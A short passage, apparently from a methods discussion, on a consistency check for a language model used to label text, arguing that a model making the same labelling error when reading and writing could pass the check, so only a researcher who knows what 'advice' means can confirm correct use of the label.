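Hansen acknowledges that the check would miss a model that confuses two labels in the same way when reading and writing, but considers this very unlikely. A subtler version of this error seems more plausible. A model that wrongly labels every how-to question as a request for advice would also write how-to questions when asked for messages seeking advice, so its wrong labels could pass the check. The check can expose inconsistent labelling, but only someone who knows what the researcher means by "advice" can tell whether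 the model applies the label correctly.
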